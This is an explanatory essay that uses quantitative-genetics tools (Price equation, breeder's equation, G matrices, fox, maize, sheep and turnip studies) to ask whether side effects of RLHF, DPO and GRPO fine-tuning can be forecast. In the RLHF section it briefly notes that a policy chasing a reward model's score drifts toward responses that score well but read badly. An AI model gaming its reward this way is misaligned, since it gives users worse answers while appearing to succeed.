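# Predicting the side effects of preference fine-tuning on language models with the genetics of correlated traits

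## Preference fine-tuning, side effects and selective breeding

Preference fine-tuning further trains a language model to give responses that people prefer, or that a reward model standing in for them scores highly. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and is a large part of what makes the model a usable assistant. It also changes abilities that nobody intended to change. For example, training that rewards helpful and polite answers can leave a model worse at translation, or better at answering questions about code.

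Breeders have faced the same problem for much longer. Charles Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that anyone who builds up one peculiarity by selection will almost certainly modify other parts of the organism unintentionally. Quantitative geneticists, who study measurable traits such as height and yield, later described this effect with equations. Breeders can use the covariances among traits, measured before selection starts, to calculate the expected change in traits that nobody selected. The question is whether similar equations could predict the side effects of preference fine-tuning. Here, a trait is any measurable property of an animal, a single response or a whole model.

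### Tuning a model on preferences

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) until those probabilities fit a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of any whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$. This distribution over responses, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the model's policy, and every method described below changes it.

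The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses. They then used ordinary supervised training on these examples, which covered about 13,000 prompts, to produce a starting model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine sampled responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

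Those comparisons trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Training fits the numbers so that the difference between two rewards gives the odds that a person prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A difference of 1 means the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 0 means either response is equally likely to be preferred. The preference labels are noisy, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

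In the last step the model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. No person labels anything at this stage. That is convenient but risky, because the reward model is only an approximation to human judgement, and a policy that chases its score without restraint will drift toward responses that score well and read badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the supervised model they had started from. The starting model is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the usual measure of distance from it is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

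$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. RLHF then looks for the policy that maximises the average of $r(x,y)$ minus $\tau$ times this divergence. The coefficient $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. (Machine-learning papers usually write it as $\beta$, but genetics needs that letter for something else.)

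This trade-off has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. In words: take each response's old probability, multiply it by a factor that grows with its reward, and renormalise. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1. With $\tau = 1$ the ideal policy favours the better one by about 2.7 to 1, and with $\tau = 0.1$ by about 22,000 to 1. A response with zero probability at the start stays at zero. Real training only approximates this solution, because the weights that set the probability of one response also set the probabilities of others.

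Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the formula as a shortcut. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \tau\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the preference probability depends only on the two policies. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training and $h(y)$ for the reward it implies, which is $\tau$ times the change in the log-probability of $y$ since the reference model. Training can then minimise

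$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h(y) = \tau\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

over a file of preferred and rejected responses. The separate reward model disappears, and so does the reinforcement learning. The KL penalty survives only implicitly, through the comparison with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The paper that introduced the method, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), reported results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF algorithms, with almost no adjustment of settings. It left open how a DPO-tuned policy generalises to unfamiliar prompts compared with a policy trained on an explicit reward model. For side effects that is an important gap, since an ability outside the training data shows itself on exactly such prompts.

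Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the reinforcement learning but simplifies it. PPO normally needs a critic, an extra network that estimates how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an ordinary one. The critic takes up a lot of memory. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, write the resulting score, the advantage, as

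$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, the two successes have an advantage of about $+1.73$ and the six failures about $-0.58$. The update then raises the probability of the first two and lowers that of the rest. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

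### Two neighbouring kinds of training

Instruction tuning is supervised training on prompts paired with good responses, which the model learns to reproduce. The training data include the demonstrations contractors wrote for InstructGPT, as well as FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. Instruction tuning uses no comparisons between responses and no reward. It often comes immediately before preference fine-tuning, so published before-and-after figures may cover both stages.

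Training on checkable answers rewards the model for correctness, not for matching anyone's preferences. For an arithmetic problem, a program might compare the model's final number with the known solution. GRPO is common in this setting, so readers cannot tell from the algorithm's name what kind of reward a study used. Soubki and colleagues ran GRPO on school mathematics problems with correctness as the reward. Their results are relevant to how untargeted traits change under reinforcement learning in general, but a gain in mathematics from such a run would be the intended effect and would provide no evidence about the side effects of rewarding politeness.

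### Alignment tax and off-target capabilities

Alignment tax is the loss of capability that accompanies training a model to be preferred, helpful or safe. Ouyang and colleagues applied the term to InstructGPT's lower scores on some public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the reference model's average score minus the tuned model's average score on a set of benchmarks that do not overlap with the preference data. A negative tax is therefore a gain.

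An average like this can hide changes in individual capabilities. If a model loses five points in translation and gains five in coding, its measured tax is zero, though its users would notice both changes. Forecasting side effects therefore requires treating each capability separately.

An off-target capability is an ability that the training signal does not aim to change, such as arithmetic when the training rewards politeness. It is not always obvious whether an ability is off-target. InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, but truthfulness was part of its training signal because the contractors took it into account when they judged responses. Translation is a clearer example of an off-target capability, since more than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English and the contractors' rankings had little to do with French.

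The choice of baseline matters just as much. Ouyang and colleagues reported their losses relative to GPT-3, but their reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so the losses combine the effects of the demonstrations and the preferences. A theory of preference fine-tuning has to explain only the effects of the preferences, so the losses should be measured relative to the reference model, which here is the supervised model.

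### Belyaev's foxes

The best-known example of the breeder's problem comes from Novosibirsk, where the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959. Dugatkin (2018) reports in *The silver fox domestication experiment* that the team tested hundreds of foxes in every generation and bred from the tamest tenth, using only their tameness scores. Within six generations, some foxes were licking the experimenters' hands and wagging their tails. In less than a decade, some also had floppy ears and curly tails, and mottled coats appeared as the work went on. Belyaev proposed that the genes behind these features were somehow tied to the genes behind tameness. Geneticists would call these physical changes a correlated response, which is a change in an unselected trait caused by selecting another.

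Researchers dispute how much of the change selection caused. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the founding animals, 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms, back to foxes that farmers in eastern Canada had bred in captivity since the late nineteenth century. The Canadian farmers had deliberately selected for white spotting, and their foxes occasionally had floppy ears. In the published frequencies that Lord and colleagues collected, white patches occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, curled tails in 9% and 1%, and ears that were late to stand up in 0.23% and 0.17%. The sources gave no statistical significance for any of these differences. Both populations were small enough for genetic drift, meaning random change in gene frequencies from one generation to the next,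 to produce large gaps between them. Lord and colleagues also found no data showing that, among the selected foxes, tamer animals were more likely to have spots.

Spotted founders do not count against a correlated response, because selection ordinarily works on variation that a population already has. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder made a related point in reply. As Gleeson and Wilson (2023) summarise it in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, signs of domestication in the founders cannot refute the existence of such signs. The objections about drift and the missing link within individuals are more serious. With only one tame line and one unselected line to compare, a difference of 12% versus 1% could be due to selection or chance.

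The argument then widened to domestic animals in general. In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues objected that Lord and colleagues' criteria were too restrictive and excluded features that most domestic animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the evidence still did not meet the burden of proof. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* supports the critics in the case of the foxes. Its samples were small, but wild foxes differed more from either farmed population than the farmed populations differed from each other, which suggests that much of the change in skull shape came before 1959.

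Even a genuine correlated response does not show which mechanism produced it, as Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021) point out in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*. One gene variant may affect both traits (pleiotropy), or two separate variants may sit close together on a chromosome and be inherited together (linkage). In chickens, domestication traits that seemed to share a location in an early cross turned out to have distinct neighbouring locations once further generations had shuffled the chromosomes. The distinction matters to forecasters because a covariance that rests on linkage can fade as breeding continues.

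Unlike Belyaev's team, which could not restart its 1959 breeding experiment with the same founders, researchers who tune language models can repeat the training from the same reference model. Repeating it with different random seeds separates a consistent side effect from an accident of one run.

### What counts as a prediction

Write $c_k(\pi)$ for the score of a policy on capability $k$. The off-target change is

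$$\Delta_k = c_k(\pi_{\text{tuned}}) - c_k(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The question is whether a forecaster can calculate the sign and size of each $\Delta_k$ before training, given the reference model and the preference signal. The forecaster may sample from the reference model, test it and inspect its weights. The forecaster may also use the prompts, the comparisons or reward model, and the planned strength of the KL penalty.

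Success at predicting side effects has three levels, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another. The lowest is explaining a change after it has happened. Soubki and colleagues did this with the Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology that splits the change in a trait's average into a covariance with fitness and a change during transmission. Their estimates followed the measured changes closely. But the calculation needs the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, which is available only after the update, so they describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them. Because an identity holds for every training run, a close fit shows that the measurements were sound but isn't evidence that the equation can predict changes.

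Predicting the sign is harder, because the forecaster has to say before training which capabilities will rise and which will fall. Soubki and colleagues have some evidence that this is possible. They tracked 15 internal features of a small model and found that those positively correlated with reward at the start generally rose during training, while those negatively correlated with it generally fell. A forecaster's accuracy still has to be compared with a baseline, because if eight capabilities in ten decline in a typical run, someone who always predicts decline will be right 80% of the time without understanding anything.

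The highest level of prediction is to forecast the size of a side effect. In the same experiment, the size of the change and its course over time differed from feature to feature, and the initial correlation did not determine either. A developer needs to know the size to decide whether to go ahead, because losing half a point in translation may be acceptable in exchange for a better assistant, while losing ten points probably is not. A forecast of size should also be more accurate than guessing that nothing off-target will change, which will often be nearly right. Breeders' equations are designed for this level of prediction, giving an expected change for every trait in the table, in that trait's own units.

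## How breeders predict changes in traits they did not select

Breeders' forecasts start with an identity that is true of any population, but it can predict change only once the breeder adds assumptions about inheritance and selection. The theory has four steps: the Price equation, Robertson's theorem, the breeder's equation, and Russell Lande's extension of the breeder's equation to many traits. Each of the first three steps requires less knowledge of the outcome than the one before it, but more assumptions. Lande's extension requires more measurements than the single-trait equation but doesn't assume that selection acts through one trait alone. The steps are in logical order; historically, the breeder's equation came first and goes back to the animal breeder Jay Lush in the 1930s.

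Suppose a maize breeder selects for longer ears and ignores the protein content of the kernels. Ear length, in centimetres, is trait X, and protein content, in percentage points, is trait Y. The breeder chooses parent plants whose ears average 3 cm longer than the population mean. The problem is to predict how this choice will change the protein content of the next generation.

### The Price equation

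George Price published his equation in the early 1970s. In it, each parent $i$ has a share $q_i$ of the population, a trait value $z_i$, and a relative fitness $w_i$, which is its number of offspring divided by the population average, so the mean of $w$ is 1. The unusual quantity is $z_i'$, the average trait value among the descendants of $i$. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) stresses that descendants count under their ancestor's label whatever they look like, so a short-eared plant with a long-eared parent counts under that parent.

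The change in the population mean is the offspring average minus the parental average. Adding and subtracting $\sum q_i w_i z_i$ splits it in two:

$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i q_i w_i z_i' - \sum_i q_i z_i = \sum_i q_i (w_i - 1) z_i + \sum_i q_i w_i (z_i' - z_i).$$

Because $w$ has a mean of 1, the sum containing $(w_i - 1)z_i$ is the covariance of fitness with the trait. The rest is the average difference between offspring and parent, weighted by how many offspring each parent has:

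$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

The covariance is the selection term, and the other part is the transmission term, which covers everything apart from selection, including mutation, a wet summer and, in Frank's example, lightning.

Suppose the maize breeder grows the next generation and finds ears 1.2 cm longer than before. The selection term is 3, so the transmission term is −1.8. Suppose also that the chosen parents had 0.3 points less protein than average and that their offspring have 0.36 points less. Then the selection term for protein is −0.3 and the transmission term is −0.06. For each trait, the two terms necessarily add up to the total change, but the equation did not predict the totals of 1.2 and −0.36, which the breeder found by growing the offspring and measuring them.

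Frank quotes two critics, the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the writer Roger Highfield, who called the equation the mathematical equivalent of a tautology and compared its answers to rabbits from a magician's hat. Frank doesn't dispute the label, which he had used himself. He replies that much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in a different way, and that a new way is valuable if it makes later derivations easier or exposes a hidden relation. Price had similar hopes for his mathematics, which he recommended for building theories rather than for numerical calculation.

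The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anyone who can supply the fitnesses and the transmission changes in advance can use the equation to make predictions, and many biologists do. The predictions are only as good as the grounds for those inputs. Soubki and colleagues' analysis of language-model training lacked these inputs before the update, so it could only explain the change afterwards. Breeders can make predictions because a theory of inheritance gives them the inputs in advance.

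### Breeding values and Robertson's theorem

That theory splits each trait value into two parts, $z = g + \varepsilon$. The breeding value $g$ is the sum of the average effects of an individual's genes on the trait, and offspring inherit it on average. The remainder $\varepsilon$ holds the effects of soil, weather and luck. It also holds the effects of particular gene combinations, which reproduction breaks up. The variance of $g$ across the population is the additive genetic variance, $V_A$, and the variance of $z$ itself is the phenotypic variance, $V_P$. Their ratio is the heritability:

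$$h^2 = \frac{V_A}{V_P}.$$

In the maize, ear length has $V_A = 4$ and $V_P = 10$, so its heritability is 0.4. Protein has $V_A = 1$ and $V_P = 5$, so its heritability is 0.2. A low heritability means that the additive effects of genes account for a small part of the differences among these individuals in these conditions, but genes can still be important to the trait.

Now assume that a parent's offspring have, on average, the parent's breeding value, so that $z' = g$. (With two parents, the expected value is the average of their breeding values, and the bookkeeping credits half of each offspring to each parent.) A parent's $\varepsilon$ then disappears in transmission, $\Delta z = -\varepsilon$, and the Price equation becomes

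$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w,g) + \mathrm{Cov}(w,\varepsilon) - \mathrm{Cov}(w,\varepsilon) = \mathrm{Cov}(w,g).$$

By Robertson's theorem, also called the secondary theorem of natural selection, the mean of a trait changes by the covariance between relative fitness and breeding value. In the maize example, the missing 1.8 cm is the part of the parents' advantage that came from good soil and luck.

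Dairy farmers do not cull their herds by milk yield alone. They may also cull a cow for lameness or bad temper, and these traits may have their own genetic links to yield. In *A mathematical model of the culling process in dairy cattle*, the geneticist Alan Robertson (1966) therefore warned against multiplying the surviving cows' advantage in yield by the heritability of yield to predict the genetic change in yield. That calculation works only if the score by which farmers in effect decide has the same regression on yield genetically as it has phenotypically, and little was known about why farmers culled. Robertson instead proposed sorting the cows into progeny groups and estimating the change directly from the covariance between the groups' average survival and average yield. Averaging over a group removes much of the chance variation between individual cows and leaves mainly the genetic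 part.

Robertson's theorem is already a model, but it makes few assumptions. It fails if mutation is biased, if the environment changes between generations, or if offspring depart from their parents' breeding values for some other systematic reason. It holds regardless of why fitness and breeding value covary. Morrissey, Parker and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Prediction of Adaptive Evolution* that the cause can be selection on the trait itself, selection on a genetically linked trait, or chance. But a breeder has to know which individuals reproduced, and how much, before calculating $\mathrm{Cov}(w,g)$, so the theorem can be used to forecast the offspring once selection has taken place, but not to compare selection schemes that nobody has tried.

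### The breeder's equation

For a single trait, breeders usually go one step further:

$$R = h^2 S.$$

$R$ is the response, the change in the mean from one generation to the next. $S$ is the selection differential, the difference between the chosen parents' mean and the whole population's mean. Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, shows that $S$ is the selection term of the Price equation. The parents' mean is the average of $zw$, and because the average of $w$ is 1, subtracting $\bar z$ leaves $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$. This equality is exact whether the breeder uses a strict cut-off or fitness rises gradually with the trait. For ear length, $R = 0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$ cm, which the breeder can calculate before planting any seed.

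Replacing Robertson's $\mathrm{Cov}(w,g)$ with $h^2\,\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$ requires two assumptions. One is that selection depends on genes only through the trait, so among plants with equally long ears, those with high breeding values must be no more likely to become parents than those with low ones. Robertson's dairy farmers did not meet this assumption.

The other is that breeding value rises with the trait along a straight line of slope $h^2$. If $h^2$ is 0.4, a maize plant with ears 1 cm above average has an expected breeding value 0.4 cm above average, and one with ears 5 cm above average has an expected breeding value 2 cm above. The line is sure to be straight if $g$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed. Normality is plausible for a trait that depends on many genes of small effect, but nobody observes breeding values directly, and the trait's distribution is a poor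 guide to theirs. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *Response to Selection for continuous traits*, simulated a million individuals whose breeding values formed two humps, as they might after a cross between two breeds, and added normally distributed environmental effects. When he selected everyone above a threshold, the ratio $R/S$ changed with the threshold, although the breeder's equation requires it to stay at $h^2$.

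Houchmandzadeh also showed that a different linear equation holds exactly for any distribution of breeding values, provided that the environmental effects are normal and fitness follows a bell curve around some best value. The equation relates the offspring's distance from that best value to the selected parents' distance from it. It is helpful where selection favours an intermediate value, but it doesn't apply to the maize breeder, who wants longer ears.

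### Two traits at once

With more than one trait, each variance becomes a matrix. The G matrix holds the additive genetic variances on its diagonal and the additive genetic covariances off it. The P matrix does the same for the trait values that anyone can observe. For the maize, with ear length first and protein second,

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1.2 \\ -1.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -1 \\ -1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

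Dividing a covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation. The genetic correlation is $r_A = -1.2/\sqrt{4 \times 1} = -0.6$, so genes that lengthen ears strongly tend to lower protein. The observed correlation is only $-1/\sqrt{10 \times 5} = -0.14$. If breeding values and environmental effects are independent, then $P$ minus $G$ gives the environmental part, with variances of 6 and 4 and a covariance of $+0.2$. Good growing conditions slightly favour both traits, and this, together with the large environmental variances, makes the correlation among plants in the field much weaker than the genetic correlation.

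The selection differentials form a vector, $S = (3, -0.3)$. The breeder never looked at protein, but long-eared plants have slightly less of it, so the chosen parents fall short by 0.3 points. A differential therefore mixes selection on a trait with selection on whatever accompanies it. In 1983 Lande and Stevan Arnold separated the two with a multiple regression of relative fitness on all the traits together:

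$$w = 1 + \beta_X (x - \bar x) + \beta_Y (y - \bar y) + e.$$

Each coefficient is the effect of one trait on fitness with the other measured traits held constant, and the vector of coefficients is the selection gradient, $\beta$. Taking the covariance of both sides with each trait gives $S = P\beta$, and solving for the gradient gives

$$\beta = P^{-1}S = \frac{1}{49}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 10 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

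The zero confirms that selection acted on ear length alone. The 0.3 means that each extra centimetre of ear length raises a plant's relative fitness by 0.3 on average.

To get the response, take the covariance of the same regression with the breeding values, as Robertson's theorem requires. If the leftover $e$ has no covariance with any breeding value, and if environmental effects have none either, the result is the multivariate breeder's equation:

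$$\Delta\bar z = G\beta = GP^{-1}S.$$

For the maize,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1.2 \\ -1.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 \\ -0.36 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Ears lengthen by 1.2 cm and protein falls by 0.36 points in the offspring. This fall is larger than the parents' own protein shortfall because the parents had long ears partly due to good growing conditions, which also raised their protein a little. The offspring inherit the genes but not the growing conditions.

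Lande had published the equation in 1979, in a study of how brain size and body size evolve together. It proved adaptable because users can decide what counts as a separate trait. Rogers lists later work by Lande and others that treated one character as separate traits in males and females, at different ages, or in different environments. The regression method was even more influential. According to Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, it led to many field studies.

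Darwin's finches show why the gradient matters. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* describes 634 medium ground finches measured in 1976, only 15% of which survived to 1977. The survivors were heavier than average and had longer, deeper bills, so all three selection differentials were positive. The gradients were positive for weight (0.477) and bill depth (0.528) but slightly negative for bill length (−0.144). Among birds of equal weight and bill depth, a longer bill did not improve survival and may have reduced it. Mean bill length still rose from 10.63 to 10.95 in the next generation because bill length was genetically correlated with weight (0.95) and bill depth (0.90).

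The same arithmetic can show how much each cause contributes to a predicted change. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Multivariate Responses to Selection*, analysed 50 inbred lines of morning glory grown in a field and predicted that selection would reduce the plants' final size by 8.6 leaves. The gradient on final size was close to zero, but the gradient on flowering time was about −0.1 per day, and the genetic covariance of flowering time with final size was about 88. Multiplying the last two gives a loss of nearly nine leaves, so selection for early flowering accounts for nearly all of the predicted change. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a loss of 21 leaves to a loss of 0.3.

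### Why observed correlations mislead

Breeders often write the correlated response in an older form that avoids matrices. When selection acts on X alone, the change in Y is

$$\Delta\bar y = i\,h_X\,h_Y\,r_A\,\sigma_{PY}.$$

Here $i$ is the selection intensity (the differential on X in units of X's phenotypic standard deviation), $h_X$ and $h_Y$ are the square roots of the heritabilities, and $\sigma_{PY}$ is the phenotypic standard deviation of Y. The formula equals $G_{XY}\beta_X$. The genetic covariance $G_{XY}$ is $r_A$ times the two genetic standard deviations, $h_X\sigma_{PX}$ and $h_Y\sigma_{PY}$, and the gradient $\beta_X$ is $S_X/\sigma_{PX}^2 = i/\sigma_{PX}$. Multiplying them cancels $\sigma_{PX}$.

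In the maize, $i = 3/\sqrt{10} = 0.949$, roughly what a breeder gets by keeping the best two-fifths of the plants. Then

$$0.949 \times 0.632 \times 0.447 \times (-0.6) \times 2.236 = -0.36.$$

The formula includes both heritabilities because the breeder can select only additive variation in X, and only additive variation in Y can respond. The observed correlation between the traits is not in the formula.

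Without the genetic correlation, the single-trait equation predicts only a sixth of the true drop in protein. The parents fell short by 0.3 points and protein has a heritability of 0.2, so the predicted change is $0.2 \times (-0.3) = -0.06$. The match with the transmission term found earlier is a coincidence. The prediction is wrong because the equation applies only when selection targets the trait itself. Here the parents' shortfall in protein came along with long ears, and the genes behind long ears lower protein much more than the field data suggest.

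The single-trait equation can also get the sign wrong. Suppose the field is uneven, and rich soil both lengthens ears and raises protein, so that the environmental covariance rises from 0.2 to 2.2. The observed covariance is now $+1$, and a survey would find slightly more protein in long-eared plants than in others. The chosen parents are 0.3 points above average in protein, and the single-trait equation predicts a gain of 0.06 points. Protein still falls by 0.36 points, because neither $G$ nor the selection gradient has changed.

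### Where the covariances come from, and how long they last

The G matrix shows how breeding values vary together, but not why. Covariances arise from pleiotropy (one variant affecting two traits), linkage (neighbouring variants inherited together) and sometimes mate choice. In LibreTexts' example, females that prefer long tails mate with long-tailed males, and their offspring inherit genes for both the preference and the tail. Selection for longer tails then strengthens the preference, even if no gene affects both traits.

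The cause of a genetic covariance doesn't affect a forecast one generation ahead, because $G\beta$ is the same whatever produced the covariances in $G$. Breeders estimate $G$ by comparing relatives. If plants whose relatives have long ears tend to be low in protein, and the relatives share no environment, then ear length and protein have a negative genetic covariance. Estimating $G$ requires many individuals and either a pedigree or families grown side by side.

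Another way to estimate a genetic correlation is to select on one trait and measure how the other responds. LibreTexts describes how Wilkinson bred stalk-eyed flies (insects with eyes on the ends of long stalks) for ten generations. In some lines he chose the males with the longest eye-stalks relative to their bodies, and in others those with the shortest. The males ended with averages of 1.29 in the long-stalk lines and 1.14 in the short-stalk lines, a gap of 0.15. The females, which he chose at random, ended with averages of 0.90 and 0.82, a gap of 0.08. If the two sexes have equal additive variance, the ratio of the gaps estimates the genetic correlation between the male and female trait at about 0.53. A breeder who estimates the correlation from this response can't use the same response to test a forecast based on it.

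Over many generations, the cause of a covariance starts to matter. If $G$ stays constant, the total change is $G$ times the sum of the selection gradients, and five rounds of the maize scheme would lower protein by 1.8 points. But $G$ describes one population at one time. Selection removes some of the variation it acts on, recombination breaks down covariances caused by linkage, and drift randomly changes the whole matrix in small populations. Houchmandzadeh adds that selection pushes breeding values away from the normal distribution, so a population that met the assumptions at the start gradually stops meeting them. Breeders therefore re-estimate $G$ as selection continues.

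### Traits nobody measured

The regression behind $\beta$ holds constant only the traits that are in it. Suppose selection also acts on a trait $u$ that the forecaster has left out, and write $m$ for the traits that the forecaster did measure. The measured traits then absorb part of the credit for the effect of $u$ on fitness, in proportion to their phenotypic covariance with it. The forecast multiplies these inflated or deflated gradients by the genetic covariances among the measured traits, and misses the true change by

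$$\text{true change} - \text{forecast} = \left(G_{mu} - G_{mm}P_{mm}^{-1}P_{mu}\right)\beta_u.$$

The error is zero if $u$ has no effect of its own on fitness, or if the genetic relation between the measured traits and $u$ is exactly what their observed relation implies. Otherwise the prediction can be too high or too low.

The mistaken forecast for protein was an example of this. Someone who measured protein but not ear length would find a gradient of $-0.3/5 = -0.06$ and predict a change of −0.06. The omitted trait contributes $(-1.2 + 0.2) \times 0.3 = -0.30$, which brings the total to −0.36. Neither more careful measurement of protein nor a larger sample would remove the bias, because it comes from what is missing from the regression. *The Effect of Unmeasured Confounders* (Walker, 2014) examined the general statistical problem with simulations in which only some of the causal traits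 were measured.

The missing variable need not be a trait. Morrissey and colleagues studied wild Soay sheep on the Scottish island of Hirta, where large animals leave more offspring and size is partly heritable. A sheep that happens to eat well may grow large and also leave many lambs, in which case size and fitness go together for a reason that no lamb inherits. Morrissey and colleagues calculated the expected change per generation by three of the methods above, with these results (plus or minus one standard error):

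| Trait | Breeder's equation, one trait | Lande's equation, four traits | Robertson's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight (kg) | +0.57 ± 0.25 | +0.55 ± 0.32 | −0.01 ± 0.41 |
| Hind leg length (mm) | +1.58 ± 0.53 | +1.39 ± 0.82 | −1.09 ± 1.28 |
| Horn length (mm) | +12.2 ± 5.3 | +5.5 ± 4.4 | +12.6 ± 9.1 |

Both versions of the breeder's equation predict larger sheep, and Robertson's theorem does not. The standard errors are too wide for the table alone to resolve this disagreement. But Morrissey and colleagues also compared the genetic and non-genetic regressions of fitness on each trait, which should be equal if the trait causes the differences in fitness. They differed significantly for weight and leg length. An unmeasured factor was therefore affecting the relationship between these traits and fitness. It was either something in the environment or a genetically correlated trait under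 opposing selection, and the researchers could not tell which from the data.

Adding more traits did not improve the prediction for weight, and it may have made the one for horn length worse. Horn length had a negative, though statistically uncertain, genetic correlation with leg length. Lande's equation therefore included the doubtful selection gradient for leg length when predicting horn length, which cut the predicted change in horn length by more than half. An error in the gradient for one trait can thus distort the predictions for traits genetically correlated with it.

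Stinchcombe and colleagues suggest a compromise: treat relative fitness as one more trait when estimating $G$. Its genetic covariances with the other traits are Robertson's predictions, and omitting a trait does not distort them. Multiplying these covariances by the inverse of the genetic covariance matrix of those other traits gives gradients that show which selection was direct and which indirect, although omitted traits can still distort the gradients. The method also needs fitness records, which a breeder deciding how to select next season does not have, so the breeder must use $G\beta$. The maize breeder still has an advantage over a researcher studying wild sheep, because someone who picks every parent by a written rule knows which traits the rule selects for.

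## How accurate these predictions have been in animals and plants

Correlated responses are harder to predict than the response of the selected trait. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* (Le Rouzic, Renneville and colleagues, 2020) summarises the results of artificial selection experiments. Over the short term, the theory convincingly predicts the change in a single selected trait, and it predicts at least the direction of correlated changes. Results can be inconsistent when selection acts on several traits at once.

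A strict test estimates the G matrix from different animals or plants than the ones whose response it predicts. It also compares the prediction with genetic change, since weather or food can shift a trait without any selection. Some studies that found a close match between theory and data estimated the G matrix from the same animals or plants whose response they predicted.

### Scented flowers and singing crickets

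In *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, Zu, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) studied a strain of *Brassica rapa*, the turnip species, that completes its life cycle in 35 to 40 days. They measured 16 traits: plant height, three flower dimensions and the amounts of 12 scent compounds. For three generations they bred a tall line from the ten tallest plants, a short line from the ten shortest and a control line from ten plants picked at random. They estimated the G matrix using the control line's pedigree.

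In that matrix, every other trait had a positive genetic correlation with height. The theory therefore predicted larger and more strongly scented flowers in the tall line, and smaller and more weakly scented flowers in the short line. Height changed in the predicted direction in both lines, though by less than predicted. Most of the scents also changed in the predicted direction, although about half of the predictions were too uncertain to rule out no change. The predictions for flower size were wrong, since flowers became larger in the short line and barely changed in size in the tall line.

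In a second experiment, insects selected among plants from the same seed stock. Each cage held 36 plants, and the researchers released five bumblebees or five hoverflies one at a time, letting each visit up to three plants. Plants that set more seed contributed more offspring to the next generation. After nine generations, Zu and colleagues calculated the predicted changes by multiplying the control line's G matrix by selection gradients estimated from seed production. With bumblebees, the observed change fell inside the prediction's 95% interval for height and for nine of the 12 scents. For seven of those nine scents, the interval also excluded zero. The prediction overestimated the change in flower size.

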